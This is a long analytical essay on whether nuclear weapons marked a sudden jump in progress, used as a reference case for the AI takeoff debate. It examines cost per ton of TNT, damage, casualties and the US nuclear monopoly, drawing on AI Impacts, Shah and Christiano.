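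This sample is less biased, but the judgments are more subjective because Sempere did not compute any trends. He warned that his interest in discontinuities might make him see too many. He also guessed that only a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test of "large and robust", which leaves 4 in 50, or 8%.

Two checks roughly support that guess. A commenter from AI Impacts noted that it had investigated eight of the technologies on the list. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust. If the same share of his 12 held up, about five in 50 technologies would have had such jumps.

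Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who takes the gradual side in the takeoff debate, also reviewed the 12. He accepted nuclear weapons, printing and rockets as sudden jumps, and thought aluminium was probably one. He also accepted spaceflight as a new capability that came from a trick of physics, though after enormous spending. He doubted most of the others. Petroleum use took off in the 1850s, but he argued that a better product often displaces a worse one quickly, so this does not show that heating or lighting improved suddenly. Radar progressed fast in wartime because governments put great effort into it, which fits the gradual view. Another commenter pointed out that computation per dollar improved at practically the same rate before and after 1959, when engineers invented the type of transistor Sempere had in mind. Shah's verdicts again leave four or five technologies out of 50.

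A rate of 8% to 10% therefore seems more defensible than 24% for jumps that would be clear in data. That rate rests on a few cases, and Shah admitted that he knew little about most of the technologies. Sempere objected that the word "robust" excludes real jumps that lack good data.

One commenter objected that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is nearly useless, because anyone who digs through enough archives can make a technology look continuous. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether a technology suddenly affected other large groups and their decisions, and asked whether progress in ships was gradual from the Aztecs' point of view. Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for smooth curves, and had counted radar as a discontinuity even though it went through several improving versions. But the criticism does apply to trend measurements like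 those AI Impacts makes, which don't by themselves show who was surprised.

### Shah's figure for AI

In the exchanges between Yudkowsky, Christiano and others that MIRI published in late 2021, participants repeatedly used a probability of about 5% for a discontinuity in AI. Sempere objected that his own count gave a much higher rate. Shah answered that 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but that several facts about AI lowered the number. Together, those facts would have put his estimate well below 5%, leaving aside the chance that his whole way of thinking was mistaken.

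The disagreement is about whether AI will jump around the time it reaches roughly human level, but a technology can jump at many other times. Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust discontinuity in AI at some point to 30%, with a rate of perhaps 2% a year if AI is that kind of technology, though he said he had not done this in a principled way. This comes to about 5.5% over any particular ten years, almost the same as the figure he was disputing. However, the calculation spreads the risk evenly over time, while defenders of an abrupt takeoff expect it to be concentrated around human level.

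Shah also argued that people have worked hard on AI for 60 years, so they have probably found the easy gains. History only partly supports this. Armies had wanted better explosives for centuries before the atomic bomb, and physicists had looked for warmer superconductors for 75 years before they found the ceramic ones in 1986. Long effort uses up the gains available from a known approach, but in both cases the jump came from a different approach.

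For that reason his remaining argument about causes carries more weight. He could not point to anything in AI's future that should produce a discontinuity, whereas he thought physics would have made the jumps in nuclear weapons and spaceflight predictable, though he conceded that this might be hindsight. The bomb was predictable in that sense by 1939, when physicists saw what fission might allow, but not in 1930, when none of them knew of a way to release the energy. The ceramics were even harder to predict, because theorists had given reasons to expect that nothing like them existed. The absence of a visible cause is therefore good evidence against a jump in the next few years but much weaker evidence over several decades.

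Finally, Shah thought the jump in dispute was far larger than most of those on Sempere's list, as if the first explosive able to destroy a city had also been able to destroy the Earth. In the AI Impacts collection, only one of the 37 trends, explosives, had a large and robust jump that multiplied the old record more than a hundredfold. That is a little under 3%, even though AI Impacts had filled the collection with technologies it suspected of jumping.

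## Cost per ton of TNT: little or no jump

The gradual view rests on theories about what buyers pay for, so it does not require every physical property, such as energy per kilogram, to improve smoothly. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) sketches two of these theories. In the first, people start a project as soon as it is reasonably cost-effective. All projects get a little cheaper every year, so anything that is a bargain this year was already a decent deal last year, and somebody would have started it then. A new technology could still be suddenly very good, but only if it was also very expensive. In the second, people search hardest for improvements in the things they care most about, and they usually find many small ones. Both theories predict steady progress in explosive energy per dollar far more strongly than in energy per kilogram, so a jump in energy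 per dollar would count heavily against them.

AI Impacts found no clear leap. These are its estimates, in 2014 dollars, with the inputs behind them.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, "1920" | $5,600 | 10 cents a pound; 0.42 times as effective as TNT |
| TNT, "1920" | $10,400 | 44 cents a pound |
| Early atomic bomb, marginal cost | $16,800 | $25 million for 20 kilotons |
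| Early atomic bombs, average cost | $111,000 | $20 billion for nine bombs of 20 kilotons |
| American arsenal planned in 2013 | $400 | $60 billion for 3,000 weapons of 50 kilotons |

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more bomb, and average cost is the cost of the whole programme divided by what it produced. Most of the figures used in the comparison are poorly supported, and correcting them favours the bomb in some cases and conventional explosives in others.

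### The price of TNT

AI Impacts describes 44 cents a pound as a 1920 price for TNT, but its footnote cites hearings on a spending bill for 1918, from a session of Congress that ran from December 1917 to November 1918. American consumer prices rose by more than half between 1917 and 1920, so the date affects the inflation adjustment. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $13,800 a ton if the 44 cents is a 1918 price, or about $16,300 if it is a 1917 price, which is almost the same as the atomic bomb's cost per ton of TNT equivalent.

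Grace's post compares a $25 million bomb with $21 million worth of TNT. She describes the bomb as a 200-kiloton weapon, which must be a slip for 20, since 200,000 tons of TNT at 44 cents a pound would have cost $176 million. Converting the price from 1918 to 1945 dollars gives $21 million for 20,000 tons, so the post may use a more accurate date for the price than the table does.

Another problem with the ammonium nitrate figure is that the witness at the hearing gave a range of 10 to 15.5 cents a pound, and AI Impacts used the bottom of it. The top would give about $8,700 per ton of TNT equivalent, even with the 1920 conversion.

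These prices are all from the First World War, when armies were buying enormous quantities of explosives. TNT seems to have been much cheaper by the Second. An account of the explosive RDX in Appalachian Places gives an unofficial, undated price of 15 cents a pound for TNT. That is $300 a ton, or about $4,000 in 2014 dollars if the price dates from 1945 and $5,000 if it dates from 1940. If the price is roughly right, an atomic bomb at marginal cost was three or four times as expensive as TNT for the same explosive energy.

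However, AI Impacts concedes that its conventional figures cover only the explosive, without casings or fuzes, and may be far too low for that reason. Military spending gives a rough upper limit on the cost of finished bombs. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit*, the United States spent $31.5 billion in 1996 dollars on bombs, mines and grenades between 1942 and 1945. American air forces dropped about two million tons of bombs, roughly half of it explosive. If all the money had gone on those bombs, they would have cost $31,500 per ton of explosive. The true figure must be lower, because the money also bought mines, grenades and bombs that nobody dropped. In the same dollars, TNT at 15 cents a pound cost around $3,000 a ton, and a $25 million atomic bomb cost about $14,000 per ton of TNT equivalent. Finished conventional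 bombs therefore cost between $3,000 and $31,500 per ton of explosive, and the atomic bomb was well within that range.

### The price of one more bomb

The $25 million figure comes from an anecdote that AI Impacts found in the text of a speech on a private website. Just before take-off for Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney answered, "About $25 million." Sweeney may not have known the actual cost, and it is unclear from the exchange whether he meant the cost of one more bomb.

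The project's accounts suggest a higher figure. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported that about $1.6 billion of the roughly $2 billion spent by August 1945 was capital spending on plants and facilities. That leaves about $400 million for running them, or $100 million for each of the four devices that existed by then. This overstates the marginal cost because it includes the months when the plants were starting up and producing very little.

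People who knew the project gave much lower figures after the war. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, testified to a Senate committee in December 1945. In the transcript reprinted in Ptak (2019), he said that delivering conventional explosive to the enemy cost $10 a pound, a figure he thought was the Army's but could not vouch for, and that atomic weapons were more than 100 times cheaper for equal tonnage. That implies less than $200 per ton of TNT equivalent for bomb and delivery together, or under $4 million for a 20-kiloton bomb. Oppenheimer would not give a direct cost, partly because he did not know it and partly because it was secret.

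The chemist Harold Urey, who had led wartime work on separating uranium, gave a still lower figure. *Atom Bombs Cheaper* (1946), a report in New Zealand's Grey River Argus, says that Urey stated in November 1946 that bombs "now cost from one to two million dollars each". Urey was vice-president of a committee under Albert Einstein that was raising a million dollars to warn the public that atomic bombs could be made cheaply and in large numbers. He had a reason to stress their low cost, but his figure fits Oppenheimer's.

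In the dollars of the mid-1940s, the estimates compare with TNT as follows.

| Basis | Cost of one bomb | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs to August 1945, over four devices | $100 million | $5,000 |
| Sweeney's answer | $25 million | $1,250 |
| Oppenheimer's testimony, delivery included | Under $4 million | Under $200 |
| Urey's statement | $1–2 million | $50–100 |
| TNT at 44 cents a pound in 1918 | | $1,050 |
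| TNT at 15 cents a pound | | $300 |

The highest estimate of the atomic bomb's cost per ton of TNT equivalent is a hundred times the lowest, and the price of TNT lies in between. AI Impacts' conclusion that atomic bombs and TNT cost about the same depends on an estimate from the upper half of that range. If Urey was right, atomic bombs were between 3 and 21 times cheaper than TNT in 1946.

### The price of the whole programme

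Most of the money went on factories, which cost the same whether they make one bomb or a thousand. If the factories cost F and each bomb costs a further m, the average cost of n bombs is F/n + m. With F at $1.6 billion and m at Sweeney's $25 million, four bombs cost $425 million each, nine cost about $200 million each and a hundred cost $41 million each. The average cost therefore depends as much on how many bombs are counted as on the weapon itself.

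AI Impacts divided the total cost by nine bombs, the number it believed the United States had made by the summer of 1946. Brookings counts only the four made by August 1945, which gives $5 billion a bomb, or $250,000 per ton at 20 kilotons each. AI Impacts also treats Brookings' total of $20 billion as 2014 dollars, but Brookings gives it in 1996 dollars. AI Impacts' other estimate of the total, $26 billion in 2014 dollars, would raise the average for nine bombs from $111,000 to $144,000 a ton. These differences matter little for the comparison with TNT, since every estimate is at least several times the price of TNT.

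The formula also gives the number of bombs the programme had to build before its average cost per ton fell to that of TNT. At $25 million a bomb, no number would have been enough, because the average can't fall below $1,250 a ton, more than either price of TNT. At $2 million a bomb, the average cost, including the factories, would have matched TNT at $1,050 a ton after about 85 bombs and TNT at $300 a ton after 400.

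### When atomic weapons became cheaper than TNT

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists the number of weapons for each year from 1945 to 1961 and their combined energy in megatons (millions of tons of TNT equivalent). The stockpile held 50 weapons in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 438 in 1951. If Urey's price is right, the programme's cost per ton of TNT equivalent fell below the price of TNT between 1949 and 1951.

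Spending records give a second estimate that doesn't depend on Urey. Brookings' *Expenditures for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research, Development, Testing, and Production, 1948-1998* (1998) reports average spending of $3.64 billion a year between 1948 and 1991, apparently in 1996 dollars. That average excludes $165 billion for weapons materials between 1948 and 1995, or about $3.4 billion a year. The table uses the combined average of $7.1 billion as an estimate of U.S. spending in every year from 1948, and adds $21.6 billion for spending up to the end of 1945.

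| Year | Weapons in stockpile | Megatons | Spending to date, 1996 dollars | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | $22 billion | $120,000 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | $29 billion | $23,000 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | $43 billion | $4,500 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.8 | $64 billion | $880 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | $78 billion | $27 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | $114 billion | $6 |

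In the same dollars, TNT cost about $3,000 a ton at 15 cents a pound and about $9,000 at the 1918 price. The average cost of nuclear weapons per ton of TNT equivalent fell below the higher price in about 1949 and the lower one in about 1951, the same years as before. The spending figures are crude, because spending varied from year to year and the table omits 1946 and 1947. But even if the government had spent twice the average every year from 1948 to 1955, the cost in 1955 would have been under $50 a ton. By then nuclear weapons were far cheaper per ton than any conventional explosive, even with all development costs included.

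Until 1953, the cost per ton fell mainly because the same factories kept making more bombs. After that, it fell because the bombs became much more powerful. Hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing light nuclei, entered the stockpile in the mid-1950s, and the average yield rose from 62 kilotons in 1953 to about 1,200 in 1955. Between 1950 and 1955, spending to date per weapon in the stockpile fell by a factor of about four, while energy per weapon rose by a factor of 37. Hydrogen bombs could make each ton of TNT equivalent very cheap without costing much more than fission bombs.

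### Was that fall a jump?

Whether the cost per ton of TNT jumped depends on which trend one extends. The average cost in the table halved about once a year between 1946 and 1953, then five times between 1953 and 1955. That put it only about three years ahead of the 1946–1953 trend, which AI Impacts would not count as a discontinuity.

The fall in cost looks much larger when compared with the trend for conventional explosives. If TNT went from about $9,000 a ton in 1918 to $3,000 in the early 1940s, its price was halving roughly every 15 years. Nuclear weapons, at $27 per ton of TNT equivalent in 1955, were nearly seven halvings below $3,000. That would put them about ninety years ahead of the trend, just under what AI Impacts calls a large discontinuity. Urey's price would put the bombs of 1946 twenty to thirty-five years ahead, a moderate discontinuity, while Sweeney's gives no jump.

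A trend based on two prices, one from a wartime peak and the other undated, is weak evidence, though. If the wartime price was unusually high, TNT was getting cheaper more slowly than the trend suggests, and the jump would be larger. AI Impacts declined to draw such a trend because it had only two conventional prices, both from the same hearing. Brookings' *Expenditures for U.S. Nuclear Weapons Materials Production, 1948-1996* (1998) notes that the government did not separate spending on fissile materials from the rest of the weapons budget until 1948, so nobody can simply look up what the first bombs cost to make. AI Impacts therefore claims only that it is unclear whether nuclear weapons were any progress in energy per dollar, and that they were unlikely to have been surprisingly cost-effective. The first claim is right for 1945, but the second is doubtful for 1946 and, in comparison with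 TNT, wrong for 1955.

AI Impacts also cites Schwartz's remark that people considered nuclear weapons "a bigger bang for a buck" by 1950 but that nobody ever validated the idea. It takes this disagreement as weak evidence that nuclear weapons were neither radically more nor radically less cost-effective than others. But Schwartz seems to have been complaining that the United States had spent more than $5 trillion on its nuclear forces with little scrutiny, which could be true even if each ton of explosive energy was cheap.

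### The choice of measure

Some critics say that cost per ton of TNT was picked because it makes the bomb look ordinary. They argue that the gap that mattered was between chemical and nuclear energy, which shaped the world after 1945. A forecaster would have learned more from measurements of the masses of uranium and its fission fragments than from any trend in the history of explosives.

Energy per kilogram is just as much a choice, however, and an odd one for many people who buy explosives. TNT also went into mining and road building, as WMAL's *War in Ukraine Causing Global Shortage of TNT* (2025) mentions, and a quarry owner has little reason to pay extra for a lighter charge. Even armies cared about the price. According to Appalachian Places, military experts at first rejected RDX partly because it cost $1.60 a pound against 15 cents for TNT. It was about 1.6 times as effective by weight,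 which was not enough to justify ten times the price. (They also thought it too dangerous to handle, and took it up after British scientists found a way of making it safer.)

The MAUD Committee (1941), the British scientific group that first judged a uranium bomb practicable, compared its cost with that of ordinary explosives four years before one existed. The committee expected a £5 million plant to produce three bombs a month, each equivalent to 1,800 tons of TNT, and concluded that the explosive would be "considerably cheaper" than ordinary ones for the energy released and the damage done. Spreading the cost of the plant over two years of production gives about £39 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $155 at the exchange rate of the time. That is about half the price of TNT at 15 cents a pound, though it excludes running costs.

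The forecast of the plant's cost was much too low. The American factory that used the method the committee had recommended cost $512 million by the end of 1945, about 25 times the forecast, though it was not built to the same specification. This matters for the critics' advice to look at the physics, because a forecaster in 1939 could use measurements of atomic masses to work out how much energy a kilogram of uranium held, but not how much it would cost to separate the useful part.

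The buyers' stated priorities give the critics a stronger argument. The MAUD Committee mentioned the low cost, but the points it considered overwhelmingly important were concentrated destruction, the effect on morale and the saving in air effort. Later American choices also show that the armed forces were not trying to get the most TNT equivalent for their money. Between 1960 and 1961, total megatonnage fell by almost half, from 20,491 to 10,948, while the number of weapons rose by about 3,600, according to the Department of Energy.

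The government was paying for qualities other than explosive yield, which also explains why the arsenal planned in 2013 would cost $400 per ton of TNT equivalent. That is much more than the $6 of 1960 and not far below the price of ordinary TNT, which WMAL puts at about 50 cents a pound, or $1,000 a ton, before the recent shortage. AI Impacts calculated the $400 by applying the 50-kiloton yield of one planned bomb to all 3,000 weapons. That bomb was to replace one with a yield of up to 360 kilotons, and at the same $20 million each, the older bomb's full yield would have cost $56 a ton.

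Grace herself pointed out another problem with using the cost figures to support the gradual view. If people start a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, a new weapon should cost about as much as the old one for the same result, and Sweeney's figure seems to fit this. But nobody had been waiting for the atomic bomb to become affordable. Governments considered it worth a significant fraction of national income as soon as they took it seriously. The price of a bomb depended on how hard it was to separate uranium or make plutonium, which had nothing to do with the price of TNT. If the costs really were about equal in 1945, that was largely a coincidence, so it is poor evidence that costs always move smoothly.

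Grace also suspected that nuclear weapons might be an exception to the pattern that jumps are rarer on measures closer to what people want. One plane can carry an atomic bomb, whereas delivering the same energy in small bombs takes many planes and crews, and these seem to cost much more than the bombs. *Atomic Bombs Are Called Cheaper to Use Than TNT* reports that Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a senior officer of the Manhattan Project, made the same calculation at a press conference. He said atomic bombing was cheaper once one counted the 2,000 bombers needed to carry a similar charge of TNT.

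Oppenheimer's figure of $10 a pound comes to $20,000 per ton of conventional explosive delivered, of which the TNT itself was at most about $1,000. The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Spread over nine 20-kiloton bombs, that is about $10,500 per ton of TNT equivalent, and modifying the bombers and training their crews would add only a few per cent. If Oppenheimer's figure is roughly right, the first nine bombs delivered energy at about half the conventional cost, even with every factory and laboratory included, and each further bomb delivered it for much less.

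## Damage and military advantage: what the bomb changed in war

Oppenheimer and Nichols both compared atomic and conventional bombing ton for ton, as though 20,000 tons of TNT equivalent did 20,000 times as much damage as one ton. A single large explosion does much less damage than that, because most of its energy goes into nearby buildings that a far smaller explosion would also have destroyed. Correcting for this hardly changes the bomb's lead over the earlier trend in explosives, but it reverses the finding that the first nine bombs were cheaper than conventional bombing.

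### The two-thirds rule

A blast spreads in all directions, so its energy fills a volume that grows with the cube of the radius. An explosion with eight times the energy therefore produces a given pressure only twice as far away. The damaged ground is roughly a circle, so doubling its radius quadruples its area. In general, the damaged area grows with the energy raised to the power two-thirds.

Blast radius grows with the cube root of explosive yield, so the blast from a 21-kiloton bomb, about the yield of Fat Man, reaches 27.6 times as far as that from one ton of TNT and covers about 760 times the area (27.6²). A fleet that could spread 760 one-ton charges evenly over a city would damage about as much ground as the bomb, with less than 4% of the energy.

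Measurements from Japan show where the rule works. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, set up during the war to study the results of bombing, sent a large staff to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its report *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* gives the average radius of structural damage to brick buildings at Nagasaki as 6,000 feet, and compares this with the radius for ordinary bombs that burst on the ground.

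| Ordinary bomb | Radius of damage | Bombs needed to match the area at Nagasaki | Number by the two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pounds | 55 feet | 11,900 | 1,900 |
| 1 ton | 110 feet | 3,000 | 760 |
| 10 tons (hypothetical) | 400 feet | 225 | 160 |

(The Survey printed 15,000 for the smallest bomb, which does not follow from its own radii.)

The rule comes close for the ten-ton bomb, especially since perhaps half of an ordinary bomb's weight is casing, but it is badly off for the small ones. The Survey's engineers explained that this is because an ordinary bomb strikes a wall sharply and briefly and tends to punch a hole in it, whereas the atomic blast lasted about a second and pushed whole buildings over. Against brick walls, the Nagasaki bomb was therefore equal to about 3,000 one-ton bombs, four times what the rule predicts but only a seventh of its TNT equivalent.

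The atomic bomb was less effective against strong buildings. Both bombs exploded high above the ground, and a 100-pound bomb bursting at ground level exerts a higher pressure within about 18 feet than either atomic bomb did anywhere in Hiroshima or Nagasaki. At Hiroshima, reinforced concrete buildings suffered structural damage across an area of 0.05 square miles, compared with 6 square miles for one-storey brick buildings.

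By the rule that damaged area grows as the two-thirds power of energy, Fat Man damaged about 160 times as much ground as the same weight of TNT in one-ton charges, and about 110 times as much as hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive of 1942. That is a much smaller jump than the factor of 4,500 in energy, but earlier progress is also smaller when measured by area. The improvement from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene was a factor of 3.7 in energy but only 2.4 in area. Repeating AI Impacts' calculation with the area figures puts the bomb about 6,100 years ahead of the trend, compared with 6,800 years using energy.

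The correction changes the cost comparison far more, because no slow trend offsets it. At Sweeney's $25 million, the bomb cost $33,000 for each one-ton charge it replaced, or 30 to 110 times the price of a ton of TNT. If it replaced 3,000 charges, as in the Survey's ratio, it cost about $8,300 per charge, or 8 to 28 times the price of TNT. Only Urey's figure of one or two million dollars brings the bomb's cost per charge close to that of TNT. These figures exclude delivery to the target, which was the larger expense for conventional bombs.

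### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Tokyo

The two atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians. The Survey gave figures of 60,000 to 80,000 dead in Hiroshima and about 40,000 in Nagasaki. In the 1970s, the two cities estimated about 140,000 and 70,000 deaths by the end of 1945, including deaths from burns and radiation sickness. On the night of 9 March 1945, five months before the atomic bombings, American bombers burned down the most crowded part of Tokyo. The Survey counted 83,600 dead and missing there.

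| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo | Average of 93 city raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Load | One atomic bomb | One atomic bomb | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Residents per square mile | 35,000 | 65,000 | 130,000 | Unknown |

The Tokyo raid destroyed more than three times as much area as the Hiroshima bomb, with a bomb load weighing about a ninth of the Hiroshima bomb's TNT equivalent. Fire raids could do this because most of the energy came from the burning city, so the bombers only had to start enough fires among wooden houses.

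The method was also new. Until March 1945, B-29 bombers attacked factories from about 30,000 feet, and fewer than one bomb in ten hit the target area. The Air Forces then switched to night raids with incendiaries from around 7,000 feet. In ten days, they burned 31 square miles of four cities in 1,595 flights and lost 22 aircraft. By the end of the war, bombers had aimed 104,000 tons of bombs at 66 cities and destroyed about 40% of their built-up area. Planners in Washington had expected to need far less. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, one wartime estimate was that 1,700 tons of incendiaries on target could burn out the industrial areas of Japan's twenty leading cities. That is slightly more than the bombers dropped on Tokyo in one night.

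The Survey also estimated how many conventional bombs it would have taken to cause the same damage and casualties as the atomic bombs. For Hiroshima the estimate was 2,100 tons: 1,200 of incendiaries, 400 of high explosive, and 500 of fragmentation bombs to kill people in the open. At ten tons a plane, that is 210 B-29s. For Nagasaki it was 1,200 tons, or 120 planes. The Survey's summary report has slightly different figures, 220 and 125 planes. Both versions assume good weather and the weak opposition that Japan could offer by August. Hills shielded much of Nagasaki, and the Survey thought that the same bomb over a large, flat city would have matched 270 planes.

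These estimates are better evidence than the two-thirds rule because they include fire damage. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT but did as much damage as 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs. In damage, it matched about 480 times its own weight in ordinary bombs, and the Nagasaki bomb matched about 260 times. Measured by TNT equivalent, the ratios are 3,400 and 4,500.

If Oppenheimer's figure of $20,000 is a fair price for delivering a ton of bombs, a conventional raid to match Hiroshima would have cost about $42 million, and one to match Nagasaki about $24 million. One more atomic bomb would therefore have been a reasonable purchase at Sweeney's figure of $25 million. But the first nine bombs cost an average of $210 million each with the whole programme included, at least five times as much as the raids they could have replaced.

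### Christiano's cost per death

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compared atomic bombing with firebombing by cost per death. He took a thesis's estimate that firebombing cost £5,000 per person killed, converted it to about $10,000, and assumed that an atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. On those figures, killing as many people by firebombing would have cost a billion dollars. He concluded that the atomic bombs produced during the war were cost-competitive with firebombing even with the entire cost of the Manhattan Project included, and that by 1950 they were about ten times cheaper.

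He rightly put a question mark after the conversion into dollars, because it depends on whether the thesis used wartime or modern pounds. A pound was worth about four dollars during the war, so £5,000 in wartime money would be $20,000. If the thesis used modern pounds, the wartime figure would be nearer $1,000, and the atomic bombs would compare far less favorably than he thought.

American records allow a separate check on Christiano's figure. The Survey attributed about 330,000 Japanese civilian deaths to air attack, of which about 100,000 were at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If nearly all the others died in the raids on cities, and the 104,000 tons of bombs dropped in those raids cost $20,000 a ton to deliver, each death cost about $9,000. This is close to Christiano's figure, but it depends on a delivery price that Oppenheimer himself would not vouch for. The cost per death also varied widely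 between raids. By the same arithmetic, the Tokyo raid cost about $400 per death, while a raid that destroyed 47% of Yokohama in under an hour killed fewer than 5,000 people.

His figure of 100,000 deaths per bomb is twice the Survey's and about equal to the cities' later estimates, but it describes two surprise attacks. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* notes that at Hiroshima the all-clear had sounded 45 minutes before the explosion, and that nearly all the schoolchildren were working outdoors, helping to clear firebreaks. Nagasaki had tunnel shelters for roughly 100,000 people, but only about 400 were in them. Nearly all of them survived, including some almost directly below the explosion. Deaths per square mile destroyed were about 43% of the resident population density in Hiroshima and 4% in Tokyo, where people heard the bombers coming.

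*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the programme's cost at $1.8 billion over its last three years. The United States had dropped two bombs and nearly had a third. Airminded's *The third atomic bomb* (2009) describes a conversation of 13 August 1945 in which an officer told a general that the next one would be ready for use on the 19th. Spread over three bombs, the cost is $600 million each. That is $6,000 per death at Christiano's toll and $12,000 at the Survey's, so Christiano's claim of rough parity still holds.

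The claim about 1950 is too weak. By then the United States had spent nearly $4 billion, in 1945 dollars, on 299 weapons, or about $13 million each. If only half of them had reached their targets and each of those had killed 50,000 people, the cost would still have been about $500 per death, roughly a twentieth of the cost per death of firebombing.

However, a high civilian death toll did not always mean a large military advantage. Hiroshima's large factories, which accounted for 74% of the city's industrial output, stood on its edge and were almost undamaged. The Survey thought they could have been working more or less normally within 30 days. Trains ran through the city two days after the attack. Nagasaki lost much more of its industry because its steel works and arms plant were inside the damaged area.

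The Survey judged that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before 1 November 1945, and certainly before the end of the year, without the atomic bombs, a Soviet declaration of war or an invasion. Historians still dispute this, and the people who sent the Survey to assess air power believed in it. The Survey also reported that Japan's prime minister used the fear of more atomic attacks to bring the Emperor into the discussion, after which the Emperor decided to surrender. On either reading, Japan was already beaten, and the bombs affected when it stopped fighting rather than who won.

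### Four years of monopoly

The American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was enough for a decisive strategic advantage but that a two-year lead was not. He also said that no other technology gave such an advantage with so short a lead, and asked people who knew the history better to correct him.

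Published figures for the number of US atomic bombs in the late 1940s conflict. According to one reply to Christiano, which draws on the journalist Eric Schlosser, the United States had barely a dozen weapons in 1948, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, from NRDC, an environmental group that tracked arsenals for decades, lists 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. The Department of Energy counted 50 and 170, so NRDC's older, unofficial estimates are too high. The figure of a dozen matches the count for 1947, when there were 13 weapons. The official counts do not show how many weapons were usable at any given time.

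In September 1945 the Army Air Forces sent Groves a study of how many atomic bombs the United States would need, with the Soviet Union as the likely enemy. The study, now in the National Archives' *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946*, listed 66 cities that contained, among other things, 95% of Soviet aircraft production and 97% of tank production. Hitting the 15 most important would take 39 bombs, and destroying all 66 would take 204, with up to six for the largest. Either plan needed another 20 bombs for enemy air bases and for targets such as canals. The planners assumed that the defenders would shoot down 35% of the bombers and that three-quarters of the remaining bombs would land close enough to their targets, so about 48% of the bombs would be effective. Allowing for this, they needed a minimum of 123 bombs and ideally 466. At the time, the United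 States had material for one bomb, or perhaps two, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data.

By this standard, Christiano's guess is surprisingly good. Two years into its monopoly, the United States had 13 bombs, a third of what the planners wanted to land on the fifteen main cities alone. Its stockpile passed their minimum of 123 between the counts for 1948 and 1949, just as the monopoly was ending. Groves thought the planners were asking for too many, since each bomb ruined at least twice the area they had allowed and a city did not need to be flattened to stop working. But if their minimum were halved to about 60, the stockpile would have reached it only some months earlier.

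Delivery was also a problem. A B-29 could fly about 2,000 miles and return, so it could reach the important Soviet cities only from bases in Europe and Asia. Several people replying to Christiano point out that these bombers were slow, that jet fighters were entering service, and that nobody had tried to stop the bombers over Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Others add that a few dozen bombs would not have kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe, that the United States could hardly use its whole stock at once, and that American intelligence could not find much of the Soviet nuclear programme. The United States also did not know how long the Soviet Union would take to build its own bomb, and some planners expected it to need ten or twenty years.

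The United States never tried to use its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. One explanation is that it could not have done so. Others, including Christiano, think it probably could have but chose not to. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had an arsenal. One person who thinks the United States could have succeeded argues that its stockpile was small because of restraint, since a government that meant to exploit its lead would have kept production and bomber forces at their wartime level. The same person argues that victory required only that an enemy surrender, and that a dozen working bombs on capitals and centres of war production would have been enough.

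The point about restraint is partly right. The third bomb was due ten days after the second, and at that pace, about three a month, the United States would have had roughly 70 bombs in the summer of 1947 instead of 13. But without more factories, it would not have reached 123 until around the beginning of 1949. The claim that a dozen bombs would have sufficed is much weaker. It is based on Japan, which had already lost its navy, its imports and control of its own airspace. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the same war after losing far more people and cities than a dozen bombs could destroy.

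Preserving the monopoly would also have required finding every hidden nuclear programme in the world, indefinitely. One commenter recalled that the CIA was still reporting in 1968 that Israel might begin work on nuclear weapons, although Israel had built its first bomb by 1966. The example is not conclusive, because a country enforcing its monopoly with threats could have demanded inspections that nobody could demand in peacetime, but its inspectors would still have needed to know where to look.

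The opposite objection is that the bomb was not special. A commenter argued that any army with four years' more progress in fighters, tanks or code-breaking would have won the Second World War. Christiano's comparison with other technologies does need more support than he gave it, but Germany was years ahead of everyone in ballistic missiles by 1944 and still lost, largely because each missile carried only about a ton of explosive. The value of a lead depends on what the leader can do with it before others catch up. The United States could do very little with its lead in 1946 and a great deal by 1949, so it had a decisive advantage, if at all, only in the last year or so of its nuclear monopoly.

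### Aircraft per city and time per target

One commenter proposed measuring the time it takes to destroy a target instead of using dollars and tons. The commenter argued that dollars per ton of TNT make a long bombing campaign look interchangeable with a single mission, when after 1945 one successful bomber could cripple any city.

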